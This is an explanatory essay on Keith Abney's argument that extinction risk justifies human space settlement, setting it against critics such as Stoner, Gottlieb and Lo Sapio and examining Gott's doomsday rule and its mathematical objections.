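# Keith Abney on space settlement as a response to existential risk

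## What does Abney ask about settling space, and why does he make an exception for extinction?

Keith Abney is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo who writes on the ethics of robots, medicine and space. In much of his work on space, he asks whether the danger of human extinction gives humanity a duty to found permanent communities beyond Earth. While everyone lives on one planet, a large enough disaster could kill everyone, but a settlement that could keep going without supplies from Earth might survive it. Abney takes this argument seriously, but for nearly every other purpose he thinks robots should go to space instead of people.

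Abney holds master's degrees in philosophy and in the history and philosophy of science from the University of Notre Dame, and another in theology from Fuller Theological Seminary, according to Cal Poly's page on Keith Abney. He is a senior lecturer and a senior fellow of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, a Cal Poly think tank that dates from 2007 and works on the risks and ethics of new technologies. He co-edited *Robot Ethics* and *Robot Ethics 2.0* with Patrick Lin, the group's director. He has also co-authored funded reports on military robots, the enhancement of soldiers and the hacking of space systems, which is the subject of *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (Lin, Abney and colleagues, 2024).

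His other writings on space include a 2014 essay with Lin on the bioethics of astronauts, the chapter "Robots and Space Ethics" (2017), a four-page article in the journal *Futures*, "Ethics of colonization: Arguments from existential risk" (2019), and a piece on space war and AI (2020). He returned to extinction in April 2025 in a talk at Allan Hancock College in California, with slides titled *AI/Robots and Ethics* (Abney, 2025). Abney's definitions and moral argument are taken here from these slides, not from the 2019 article. The account of the 2017 chapter comes from *Who Should Explore Space*, a detailed summary by the philosopher John Danaher (2019), who sympathises with the chapter but doesn't accept all of it.

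### Existential and catastrophic risk

Abney borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilization never recovered would also count. A catastrophic risk threatens very great harm, such as millions of deaths, but humanity could still recover from it. Abney's example is climate change, which may kill millions but which he does not regard as an existential risk in the short or medium term. Bostrom also proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people who want to do good on the largest scale should maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

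The two kinds of risk differ partly in size, but Abney puts more weight on what happens afterwards. People usually learn to live with a dangerous technology by changing their procedures after early failures. Survivors of a lesser catastrophe can still do this, but an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from it, so the precautions have to work the first time, without evidence from earlier failures. Abney calls this the first-generation problem.

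In the slides, Abney says that whether a risk is acceptable ordinarily depends on whether the people at risk consent and know what they are consenting to, whether they are especially vulnerable, and how bad and how likely the harm would be. He then asks whether existential risks are so different in kind that these considerations no longer apply, or give way to something else. The answer matters for space settlement because a settlement on Mars is hard to defend by the ordinary standards of consent and harm.

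### The Reno meeting and the special issue

The 2019 article grew out of an intense email debate about whether humans should colonize other worlds at all. The debate began among members of the Society for Social and Conceptual Issues in Astrobiology, which discusses the wider questions raised by space exploration and the search for life elsewhere. They continued it in a panel at the society's second biennial meeting, in Reno, Nevada, in 2018. In an announcement from Clemson University, Kelly Smith, a philosopher and biologist there and the society's founding president, called the panel "as stimulating as it was frustrating" because it had covered so little of the subject. Smith and Abney then edited a special issue of *Futures* so that the participants could continue the debate in print.

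The issue opens with a joint piece in which all 15 of its authors answer one another informally. Smith, Abney and colleagues (2019), in *The Great Colonization Debate*, took up six questions:

- Does humanity have a moral duty to preserve itself by colonizing space?
- Does any such duty depend on humanity's good behaviour?
- Would colonization be good or bad, in the long run, for Earth's other inhabitants?
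- What should people who care about the matter be working towards now?
- Are there alternatives to the traditional model of a colony?
- Is it permissible to send people into conditions that will probably be hellish, even if they consent?

Some contributors held that humans should stay out of space until they have shown that they can look after Earth, and that public enthusiasm for colonies owes much to an uncritical taste for conquest. Linda Billings, a consultant to NASA's astrobiology programme, called her essay "Colonizing other planets is a bad idea". Others replied that colonies may be the best long-term chance of saving humanity and other species from an ultimate disaster. They argued that if anyone has moral obligations at all, there must be a strong one to preserve the only beings known to be capable of moral reasoning. The philosopher Gonzalo Munevar called his contribution "An obligation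 to colonize outer space". Abney's interest in existential risk puts him nearer to Munevar than to Billings, but two years earlier he had published a long case against sending people into space.

### Why robots should go instead

In the abstract of "Robots and Space Ethics" on PhilPeople, Abney lists activities in space that raise ethical problems, from defence against asteroids to tourism, settlement and terraforming (making another planet habitable). He then notes the assumption that these activities require human astronauts. Danaher sorts the usual reasons for exploring space into adding to knowledge, giving the human spirit an open future, and reducing existential risk. Abney says the first two seldom require a crew.

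Abney begins by pointing out that people need oxygen, food, water and a delicate partnership with the microbes inside them, while robots need none of these. Robots also withstand radiation better and cannot catch an infection from an alien microbe. Abney documents physical and psychological illnesses that spaceflight causes, though he notes that the studies are somewhat doubtful because so few people have flown. Several robotic probes have been lost while trying to land on other worlds, but losing a probe mainly means losing money and data, whereas the same accident with a crew aboard would be a tragedy like those of the space shuttle.

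The comparison depends on the premise, which Danaher makes explicit, that humans matter morally in a way that robots do not. Few people would dispute this for the probes flown so far, but it may not hold for every future machine. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), an essay on what starships might do for human thought, includes an open question about what rights and responsibilities an artificially intelligent interstellar probe would have.

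Ian Crawford, whom Danaher considers the foremost defender of human space exploration on intellectual grounds, grants that robots are central to exploration but holds that people on the spot could make observations and run experiments that robots currently cannot. Abney argues that robots already gather most of what anyone learns about space, and sees no obvious reason for this to stop. He adds that claims about what only a human can do usually describe the limits of current robots, which engineers keep improving.

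The second point seems stronger. Robots have done most of the exploring partly because nobody sent people. Between the end of the Apollo missions in the early 1970s and 2019, when Danaher was writing, no astronaut went much beyond low Earth orbit. The record therefore shows that robots can do a great deal, but not that they explore better than people would have. Cost does support Abney's position. The astronomer Martin Rees and the science writer Donald Goldsmith make a similar case in *The End of Astronauts*, arguing that robots can outperform astronauts in exploration far more cheaply and without risking anyone's life. They grant that astronauts have a separate benefit, which is inspiring young people to take up science.

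Danaher's main objection concerns benefits of that sort. Crawford also expects human spaceflight to enrich art and stimulate ethical and political thought, by giving people new surroundings and new forms of society to deal with. Danaher finds no answer to this in the chapter, and thinks humans would have to go to get these gains in full. He does suggest on Abney's behalf that artists might draw on robotic missions, that the gains are too vague to count for much, and that it would be odd to endanger people to give philosophers new dilemmas.

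The objection looks weak for ethics, at least. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* lists moral questions that interstellar travel would prompt, such as whether it is right to confine several generations of people aboard a slow ship, or whether there is a duty to spread life to places that have none. Philosophers can already work on both questions from Earth. Art is a harder case, since a painter or novelist who has lived on Mars may well know something that a rover's pictures do not convey, and Abney's argument about improving technology does not address that.

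The appeal to the human spirit seems to require people even more clearly, and Danaher reads Abney as almost conceding this. Abney's answer is mostly about who should pay. People who long to travel in space can go as tourists, and the public can treat their trips as a luxury. If public money goes to space at all, Abney thinks it should fund robots, because there are better uses for the money a crew would cost. He also suggests that people could take part remotely, using virtual reality to see and feel what a robot's sensors detect on another world.

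Danaher likes this last idea but doubts that it would work, because of the signal delay. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so someone who turned the robot's head would wait six minutes or more for the view to change. For a robot at the nearest star, the wait would be over eight years. Danaher suspects the result would be an immersive but largely passive simulator. This is a fair criticism of the proposal as a substitute for travel, but it doesn't affect the argument about cost.

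Umbrello and Wood (2023) argue that humans should lead certain space voyages, with robots assisting them. Abney also allows some human travel, but only for a reason strong enough to outweigh the harm to the travellers.

He and Lin had described those harms three years before the chapter, in *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*, an essay for *Slate*. They were responding to Mars One, a since-defunct Dutch venture that was choosing volunteers for a one-way trip to Mars, where they would be the first residents and star in a reality television show. Lin and Abney asked whether it was ethical even to recruit for what was essentially a suicide mission, or whether doing so exploited people with an overdeveloped sense of adventure. They imagine a ship with a crew of four, five days from landing, when a leak leaves too little oxygen for everyone. Three can live if one person dies at once, but at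 most two can if the captain waits even a day. Should the captain choose the doctor, the engineer or the scientist, or have them draw straws? Lin and Abney advise settling such questions before the launch.

Adults can volunteer for all this, but children cannot, and to Lin and Abney births in space can seem inhumane. Nobody knows whether a fetus would develop normally in low gravity and high radiation, and testing this would be unethical. A child of the Mars One settlers would have grown up in a cramped habitat with no prospect of leaving. Even if all went well, the settlement would have had only about two dozen people after ten years. Studies of young apes in captivity suggest that such an upbringing produces abnormal fearfulness and little desire to explore, which are poor traits for a colonist. The last question of the *Futures* debate, whether consent makes it acceptable to send people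 into a hellish situation, therefore applies only to the first generation, since their children would have no chance to consent.

### The exception

Abney argues against sending astronauts mostly because robots can get what people want from space more cheaply and with less suffering. He makes an exception for extinction because the goal there is for people themselves to survive, which a robot cannot do for them.

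Even for preventing extinction, Abney gives robots much of the work. According to Danaher's account of the chapter, autonomous machines could watch for asteroids and deflect them, or help re-engineer the climate, protecting everyone on Earth without anyone having to leave. But such defences might fail. In his slides, Abney gives a ten-kilometre asteroid as an example of a very serious and very improbable harm, and he cites the dinosaurs as evidence that the probability is not zero. If such an asteroid got through and destroyed human life on Earth, the only survivors would be people already living on another planet or aboard an interstellar ship. Anyone who accepts a duty to prevent human extinction therefore has a reason to support at least some human spaceflight.

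The risk of extinction is a reason only for a permanent settlement that can feed, repair and repopulate itself, not for tourism, scientific expeditions that return, or an outpost that depends on supplies from Earth. The worries about children apply most to that kind of settlement. Inspiration Mars, a competitor of Mars One, planned to recruit older married couples, partly to avoid the problem of babies in space. But a settlement of such couples would die out within a generation, so it could not serve as a refuge.

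In 2014, Lin and Abney saw no clear and present danger, such as an asteroid on its way to Earth, that would justify raising children on Mars as an experiment, but they allowed that there may be very good reasons to go, including humanity's survival. Abney's later arguments bear on how to weigh these considerations. He uses his Extinction Principle, that one must never allow all creatures capable of moral obligation to die out, to argue that the duty to prevent extinction outranks any other. In his interstellar doomsday argument, he argues that there may be less time than people suppose.

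By 2025 Abney was asking whether settling space is the only solution to existential risk, including risk from AI, and whether the burden of proof now lies with those who oppose it. On the same slide he raised three doubts: settlement might extend or worsen conflicts on Earth, the money might do more good elsewhere, and AI and robots might do the job better.

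## Does the danger of extinction create a duty to settle space?

Most people who defend settlement as a protection against extinction rely on the same short argument. The philosopher Ian Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, states it for Mars:

1. People should act so as to make the human species last as long as possible.
2. Colonizing Mars is likely to do that.
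3. Therefore people should colonize Mars.

Stoner notes that critics and supporters have mostly argued about the second premise and taken the first for granted. In his 2025 slides, Abney gives two arguments relevant to the first, one from consequences and one from duty. He concludes that reducing existential risk comes before every other goal, which is slightly different from Stoner's premise. He states the second premise only as a condition, saying that if colonizing other planets minimizes existential risk, then it is humanity's highest duty.

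### A near-infinite loss

The first argument is addressed to consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. They can work out an act's expected utility by multiplying each possible benefit by its probability, then subtracting the same product for each possible harm. Abney treats extinction as the loss of near-infinite value. Any chance of preventing it, however low, would then outweigh any chance of a finite good, so consequentialists should put existential risk ahead of hunger, poverty and cancer.

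This doesn't work for a value that is merely very large. Suppose a project has a 10⁻²⁰ chance (one in a hundred billion billion) of saving 10¹⁶ lives, which is over a million times the present population. Its expected value is 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹⁶, or 0.0001 of a life, so a project that is certain to save one person is worth ten thousand times as much. However many lives a project might save, saving one person for certain is better if the project's chance of success is low enough.

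Abney could reply that the stakes are larger than 10¹⁶. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that each could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people, and the same tiny chance of saving them would be worth 1,000 lives. But the verdict then depends on which estimate of the future population one accepts. It also depends on the probability, and nobody has a method for telling a chance of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁵.

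A truly infinite value causes a different problem, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite. A well-planned Mars settlement and a badly planned one would have the same expected value, and so would staying at home if it had even a minute chance of helping. A rule favoring the act most likely to secure the infinite good seems sensible, but it isn't part of the formula in the slides, and it would make hunger and cancer count only as tie-breakers. Bostrom mentions the infinite case in a footnote and sets it aside.

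Bostrom himself concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Even on his lowest estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically hasten or delay expansion by only years or decades. Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years. A utilitarian should therefore minimize existential risk, which is close to his maxipok rule.

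Bostrom's argument helps Abney less than one might expect. Bostrom thinks most of the value lies in a widely settled universe, and he wants to lower the risk of extinction in order to get there, whereas Abney wants an early settlement to lower that risk. A consequentialist who accepted Bostrom's reasoning would pay for an early settlement only if it reduced the risk by more than the same money spent on alternatives such as asteroid defence or preventing pandemics.

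The argument also depends on counting people who may never exist. Abney's slides mention the choice between person-affecting and person-neutral ethics but do not settle it. On a person-affecting view, obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist, so no one loses anything if a possible person is never born. Bostrom calculates that the loss from sudden extinction, on this view, would be about 40 years of life for each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He puts this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make it a very important concern but not an overriding one. He adds that some people now alive might survive to enjoy a settled universe if medicine could halt ageing. Even a 1% chance of this could be worth an enormous amount to them, so speed would matter as well as safety.

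The enormous value is also not obviously positive. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* defends the claim in its title and traces nearly all the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future to scenarios in which humans or their successors colonize space. If most of those lives were miserable, the same multiplication would count against settlement. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* therefore considers s-risks, the dangers of suffering on an enormous scale, alongside the extinction risks that settlements might reduce.

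### The Extinction Principle

Abney's second argument is for deontologists, who think that morality consists at least partly of duties that hold whatever the total of good results. It rests on his Extinction Principle, which forbids ever allowing all creatures capable of moral obligation to die out. He concludes that there is an absolute duty, one that no other duty can override, to keep in existence beings that can obey absolute duties. The slides give this in a few lines. The reasoning could be filled in like this:

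1. There are absolute duties.
2. Only beings capable of moral obligation can obey them.
3. If all such beings died out, nobody could obey any absolute duty.
4. Therefore there is an absolute duty to keep such beings in existence.

The fourth line does not follow from the other three. People have a duty to keep their promises, but not to make promises just so they can keep them. Similarly, parents' duties to their children don't oblige anyone to become a parent. Nobody would violate a duty in a world without moral agents, even though nobody would obey one.

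Abney could fill the gap with another premise, for example that having some beings who act morally is valuable in itself. Many people would agree, but this is a claim about value, and anyone who accepted it would still have to weigh it against other valuable things. He might also point to duties that take time to carry out. Parents of young children owe them years of care, so it would be wrong for them all to choose to die tomorrow. Such duties give each generation a reason to stay alive until it has fulfilled them, but no reason to produce the next generation.

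Abney also treats the duty never to allow extinction and the duty to minimize existential risk as the same, but they differ. A permanent collapse of civilization is an existential catastrophe too, but its survivors would still be moral agents, so the Extinction Principle would not forbid it. A duty to minimize risk is also much more demanding than most duties. If it were absolute, people would have to spend every hour and every dollar that could reduce the risk a little further, whereas an absolute duty not to lie leaves them free to do anything that doesn't involve lying.

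If there are other absolute duties, Abney also has to explain why this one takes priority. His best reason is probably that nobody can obey the others once everyone is dead. But if the duty to prevent extinction always takes priority, it would justify forcing people to go to Mars and have children there when too few volunteer. Lin and Abney's worries about consent and about births in space would then not matter in the one case where Abney thinks humans may need to go.

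The Extinction Principle concerns moral agents, whether or not they are human. Human extinction would not violate the principle if intelligent aliens exist and have a morality. Artificial moral agents could satisfy it too, which weakens Abney's exception to the rule that robots should go to space instead of people. Although a robot cannot survive on humanity's behalf, one capable of moral obligation could do what the principle requires. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks whether extinction caused by a superintelligence with the wrong values would be bad, and finds the question deceptively complex. On Abney's principle alone, the answer would depend on whether the machine was a moral agent. Anyone who finds that unsatisfactory probably cares about humans for a reason the principle leaves out.

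Abney ends the slide by saying that virtue ethics may disagree, but he does not say how. Virtue ethicists ask what an act reveals about the character of the people who do it. Lo Sapio (2026), in *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle*, describes one such objection by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow wrote in 1999 that people who would terraform Mars show hubris and an insensitivity to the beauty of a unique landscape. His objection applies more to terraforming a planet than to living on one in enclosed habitats. A virtue ethicist might also consider it prudent to prepare a refuge, so the disagreement Abney expects would probably be about how and why people settle space.

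### Green's argument from self-preservation

Like Abney, Brian Green (2016) bases a duty to survive on the needs of morality itself. In *Remarks by Brian Green*, he borrows the idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued against Kant that the only categorical imperative is that humankind must exist. Green reasons that there is no morality without people, so anyone who is to act morally must first exist. He calls this the highest moral principle and concludes that humanity needs back-up civilizations beyond Earth. He also thinks reducing the risks on Earth is vital, but believes they are getting worse despite decades of effort.

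Green's argument has the same gap as Abney's. People must exist in order to act morally, but this doesn't show that they must ensure someone always exists. Green starts from humankind, so unlike Abney, he could not count a machine as a successor without changing the principle.

Green's second reason is that if everyone died, all human effort throughout history could be for nothing. With one self-sustaining settlement, a disaster might kill 99.99% of people and their accomplishments would still have a future. This may persuade even someone with a person-affecting view, because it makes extinction a loss to people who have already lived. However, humanity will presumably end some day wherever it lives. If an ending makes everything pointless, a settlement only postpones that, and if it doesn't, extinction is a smaller loss than Green suggests.

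Some philosophers doubt that a settlement would benefit humanity as a whole. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, quotes a group led by James Johnson-Schwartz, who point out that the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants, while everyone on Earth would still die. Ćirković answers that nobody asked which humanity the eradication of smallpox would save. The comparison isn't very good, because eradication protects people everywhere, while a town on Mars would rescue nobody left on Earth. But Abney and Green want somebody to survive, whoever that is, so their arguments don't require a settlement to save people on Earth.

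Green harshly criticizes people who reject the duty. He calls the view that humanity deserves its coming extinction and should leave other worlds alone "necrotic ideology," in remarks quoted by the magazine *Reason* and reported in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why we Should Terraform the Galaxy*. In a 2022 textbook, he also calls the view incoherent because it is an ethical argument for removing ethics from the universe.

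### Stoner's reply

Stoner disputes this charge of incoherence. He lists Abney's 2019 article, along with work by Green and Kelly Smith, among defences that often accuse opponents of incoherence, misanthropy or both, and he answers them with a story.

Bea, an explorer, crashes on a distant planet called Claire. Her engines and radio are beyond repair, but food is plentiful, and she befriends the Rock Lobsters, an intelligent and gentle species that makes sand paintings and tends her wounds. The lobsters have no concept of obligation and have never needed one, so Bea is the only moral agent on the planet. Then she discovers that her brain waves are killing the lobsters and much else. Thousands of species will be extinct within a decade unless she dies, but they will recover if she does. After trying every technical remedy she can think of, she stops eating and dies.

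Stoner draws a modest conclusion and an ambitious one. The modest one is that a person can coherently prefer that humans go extinct sooner rather than later, without hating humanity. Bea removes herself, the only moral agent on Claire, for the sake of things she values, and Stoner sees no more contradiction in this than in a soldier falling on a grenade to save friends. The ambitious conclusion is that humans on Earth are in Bea's position and should choose extinction too, because they have already destroyed countless species, mostly without malice, and show little sign of stopping. Nobody would have to die early, since people could stop having children, and Stoner thinks this smaller sacrifice makes the duty stronger.

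The modest conclusion seems right. Rock Lobsters can suffer and flourish without having any morality, so an agent can have moral reasons to protect a world that will contain no agents. A defender of Abney could accept this and still hold the Extinction Principle, since a principle may be true even if people can deny it without contradicting themselves, but they would need a different argument for it.

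They could also object that Bea's death doesn't clearly break the principle. She has no idea whether humanity is thriving on Earth or has perished. Stoner thinks this should make no difference to her choice, but it does affect what the case tests. Even if she were the last human, she could not continue the species just by living out her life. In another of Stoner's versions, Bea is harmless but has frozen embryos with her, and any fetus she carried would devastate the planet. If she also knew that everyone on Earth was dead, she would be deciding whether there would ever again be a human being, and perhaps a moral agent, anywhere. The Extinction Principle would require her to have the children and let the lobsters die. Some readers will find that monstrous, but there would probably be less agreement than about the original story.

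The ambitious conclusion is easier to resist. Bea is the only danger to Claire that Stoner mentions, but Earth's animals also face asteroids and, eventually, an ageing Sun, and humans are the only species that might protect them. Stoner could answer that people currently do far more harm than an asteroid is likely to do soon. The objection therefore depends on how far ahead we look and on whether people would use their abilities to protect other species.

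Stoner also considers the objection that people, unlike Bea, could learn to live lightly. He imagines a Bea who could change her thought patterns but would rather not, and says she must either change or die. She may not go on destroying the planet while hoping to reform one day. This demand is reasonable, but it gives humanity a choice between reform and extinction, and no reason to prefer extinction. Stoner has to rely on his doubt that people will ever reform to supply that reason.

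A defender of settlement might add that if Bea's engines had worked, she could have flown to a lifeless moon. Her duty was to stop harming Claire, and leaving would have achieved that just as well as dying. Nobody has a plan to move eight billion people off Earth, so leaving Earth is not a practical answer to environmental destruction. But a settlement on a lifeless world would have no Rock Lobsters to harm, and Stoner's analogy gives no reason for the people there to die out. Stoner does not object to all activity in space, and he suggests that people moved by curiosity, creativity or care might have good reasons to go.

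### From permission to obligation

Even if humanity ought to survive, it may not follow that anyone must settle Mars. Joseph Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) addresses this gap in reply to an earlier paper, in which Stoner argued that colonizing Mars would wrongly damage an object of scientific interest. Gottlieb accepts a duty to avoid such damage but thinks humanity's survival outweighs it.

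Gottlieb asks readers to imagine a newly discovered pyramid containing a vial that offers the best chance of curing cancer. Researchers can reach the vial only by destroying the pyramid and everything else in it. Gottlieb thinks they may do so even if the chance of a cure is only 30%, his conservative estimate of the chance that a Mars colony succeeds. He argues that if saving many lives justifies this, saving the species surely justifies damaging Mars. The 30% is an assumption, though, and it covers only whether the colony works. The chance that the colony saves humanity is lower, because a disaster would also have to kill everyone on Earth and spare Mars.

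At most this shows that colonizing Mars is permissible. For an obligation, Gottlieb sketches a longer argument. Humanity has an obligation to ensure its long-term survival, so it must undertake whichever feasible projects make survival most likely, and colonizing Mars is among them. He lists four things that a defender would still have to do:

- Defend the obligation to survive. If it is an obligation to future people, it is hard to say whom extinction would wrong, since those people would never exist.
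- Compare the costs and benefits of colonizing Mars with those of other measures, such as reducing nuclear stockpiles and limiting climate change.
- Show that the obligation still holds after weighing it against conflicting ones.
- Say what it requires of people living now, and how strongly.

Abney tries to address the first and third of these with his Extinction Principle. It posits a duty to keep moral agents in existence, which avoids the puzzle about whom extinction would wrong, and it makes that duty absolute, so it does not have to be weighed against anything else. The principle does not help with the other two. An absolute duty to minimize existential risk would require settling Mars only if settlement were part of the best available plan, and the claim that we should settle it now would need a separate argument.

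Lo Sapio thinks the argument should go about as far as permitting settlement under certain conditions. He starts from what he calls the cosmic bet, which is that because nobody knows whether humanity is the only self-aware intelligence in the universe, it is prudent to bet that humanity's survival matters and to accept moderate, reversible costs to protect it. He limits this bet with his positive cosmic redundancy principle, under which investing in settlement is permissible, and sometimes prudent, provided that it doesn't weaken people's duties on Earth.

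A programme would have to meet four criteria. Its sponsors must already meet a minimum standard of sustainability on Earth, including real action on the Paris climate agreement. The programme must produce benefits on Earth that independent auditors can verify, such as better water recycling. It must comply with international space law. Its official publicity must not present another world as a "backup planet", because Lo Sapio fears that people who believe in a Planet B will take less care of this one. Abney's slides would fail this last criterion because they use the phrases "backing up" the biosphere and "space backup".

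The requirement of benefits on Earth is hard to reconcile with the bet. If a settlement is worth having because it might prevent an irreversible loss, it is odd to forbid it for failing to improve water recycling. The sustainability requirement makes more sense, because a species that ruins its only planet in the next century will not be able to settle space. But it could stop a country with a poor climate record from building a refuge that would have worked. Lo Sapio would accept that result, but Abney could not if settlement were the best way to minimize existential risk, because he holds that the duty to minimize that risk overrides any duty it conflicts with.

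## Is there reason to think that time is short?

People could have a duty to protect humanity's future without having to settle space soon. If they are likely to be safe on Earth for thousands of years, they could wait until the technology is cheap and they know whether children can grow up healthy on Mars. Green wants settlement soon because he thinks the dangers on Earth are getting worse. Abney has a different reason, which he calls the interstellar doomsday argument. He uses how long humanity has been sending robots between the stars to estimate how long it will continue, and concludes that there may not be much time left.

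### Gott's rule

Abney's estimate uses a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in *Nature* in 1993. Gott first saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was about eight years old. He assumed nothing was special about the date of his visit, so he was equally likely to have come at any point in the Wall's lifetime.

Let r be the share of a thing's lifetime that has passed when someone observes it:

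r = past / (past + future)

If r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At r = 1/40, one part of the lifetime has passed and 39 parts remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At r = 39/40, it is 1/39 as long. So there is a 95% chance that the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For the Wall, that range was about ten weeks to 312 years, and it fell 20 years later.

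The same reasoning gives the chance that a thing's future will be at least k times as long as its past. This requires r to be no more than 1/(1+k), and the chance of that is 1/(1+k). So a thing has a 1/2 chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 1/4 chance of lasting at least three times as long again.

Abney bases the rule on the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers in their reference class. A reference class is the group people count themselves among, in this case those who live while humanity is sending robots to the stars.

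Abney dates the interstellar age from August 2012, when the probe Voyager 1 entered interstellar space. In his 2025 slides, he takes the elapsed time as 13 years and gets a range of 122 days to 507 years. By December 2026, the elapsed time is about 14.3 years and the range is 134 days to 557 years. By the same method, the interstellar age has an even chance of ending by early 2041 and a one in eight chance of lasting another century.

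In *Who Should Explore Space*, Danaher calculated the forecast for 2019 as 66 days to 273 years. Every year that passes without a disaster adds 39 years to the upper limit. This is consistent, and *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses a similar assumption, that the expected future of signals from alien technology is proportional to their age. But it means that Abney's range is alarming mainly because interstellar probes are new.

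### The silent sky

Abney's second reason for worry starts from his estimate that the galaxy has about 40 billion Earthlike planets, on average two to three billion years older than Earth. A civilization on one of them could have built von Neumann probes, robots that copy themselves using material they find at each star. Abney calculates that such probes, traveling at 1/40 of the speed of light, would fill the galaxy in about 4 million years, less than 1/3,000 of its age. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the physicist Frank Tipler suggested 300 million years, in an argument that Carl Sagan disputed. Even that is short compared with a head start of two billion years, so if no probes are here, lack of time is probably not the reason.

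The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it rare for matter to develop into a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The filter may be behind us, for example if life rarely begins. Abney fears that it is ahead, and that every civilization goes extinct soon after reaching our level of technology. He calls this possibility "Doom Soon".

We cannot tell from the silence which is right, because the sky would be equally quiet either way. Tipler and the astrophysicist Michael Hart took the missing probes as evidence that nobody else is out there. Tipler called his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts. If they are right, humanity may already have passed the filter.

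Even if the filter is ahead of us, it may not be close. The probes we would expect to see from other civilizations, but don't, are ones that copy themselves. Voyager 1 can't do that, so whatever stops other civilizations could happen at any time before they build such machines. They might stop only because the machines are too expensive. If the filter instead kills nearly everyone, either it also killed the civilizations that tried to settle other planets or it struck before they could try. A filter ahead of us would be frightening, but it would also be some evidence against relying on settlement to escape it.

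### Choosing the clock

Gott's rule gives very different results depending on what it is applied to. Gott has used it for human spaceflight and for *Homo sapiens*, among many other things. The table shows the results for these two and for two ways of dating the interstellar age.

| What the forecast is about | Age in December 2026 | 95% range for its future | Chance of another century |
|---|---|---|---|
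| Interstellar robots, from Voyager 1's crossing in 2012 | 14.3 years | 134 days to 557 years | 12.5% |
| Interstellar robots, from Voyager 1's launch in 1977 | 49 years | 15 months to 1,900 years | 33% |
| Human spaceflight, from 1961 | 66 years | 20 months to 2,600 years | 40% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 99.95% |

Extinction would end all of these, so the last row seems the most relevant, and it gives no reason to hurry. Abney could answer that our species' long record is misleading. Gottlieb (2022) points out in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* that most existential risks apart from asteroids are recent and come from human activity, so having survived for 200,000 years is little comfort. That is a good reason to distrust the last row. It doesn't support the first row, though, because the date a probe left the solar system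 has nothing to do with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

Counting years is also a problem, because the self-sampling assumption is about observers, and a century with more people contains more observers. Bostrom therefore measures time in births in his chapter *The Doomsday Argument*. With about 60 billion births so far, Gott's rule predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. If the population settled at 12 billion and people lived to 80, there would be a 75% chance of extinction within 1,200 years.

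### Are we random observers?

Gott admits that his rule does not work at a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin and so have not arrived at a random point in it. Abney's argument has the same problem. He published it in 2017, prompted by Voyager 1's crossing five years earlier. Even if humanity sends probes to the stars for a million years, the people who first notice that it is doing so will live at the start of that period, and if they apply Gott's rule, they will conclude that the end is probably near.

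The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar point about the older doomsday argument, which is based on births. His *Statistisk signifikans och Armageddon* (2013), an article for Swedish mathematics teachers, suggests that people might think of the argument only early in history and later move on to better ideas. Everyone who used it would then badly underestimate how many people were still to come.

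His main criticism is of the mathematics. A person chosen at random from everyone who will ever live has a 5% chance of being among the first 5%. Supporters of the argument then substitute the 60 billion people born so far and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the total will not exceed 1.2 trillion. But the 5% chance applies to picking a random person from a fixed total. After the substitution, nothing in the formula is random, and nobody has said how likely the various totals were to begin with.

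Häggström compares this to a mistake about baldness. Sweden's prime minister was bald when Häggström wrote, so the probability that the prime minister was bald was 100%, but a bald Swedish man had only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being prime minister. Häggström also considers treating the argument as a significance test, which would be wrong at most 5% of the time over many independent trials. But anyone who repeats the test today gets the same 60 billion. Independent trials would require choosing people from all of history, including those not yet born.

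In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) finds the same mistake in Gott's rule. He explains that the rule is true of a large collection of things whose ages nobody has looked up. Once we know how old something is, we need to know how long things of that kind tend to last. In 1996, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by then, whereas assuming that each club had an equal chance every year gave 26%. Caves concludes that people should use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

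### The best defence

Monton and Kierland carefully defend this kind of reasoning in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers and reads on signs that one geyser has been shooting for ten minutes and another for years. It would be surprising to see the second one stop just then, but not the first. So age seems to be evidence of how much longer something will last when there is no other evidence.

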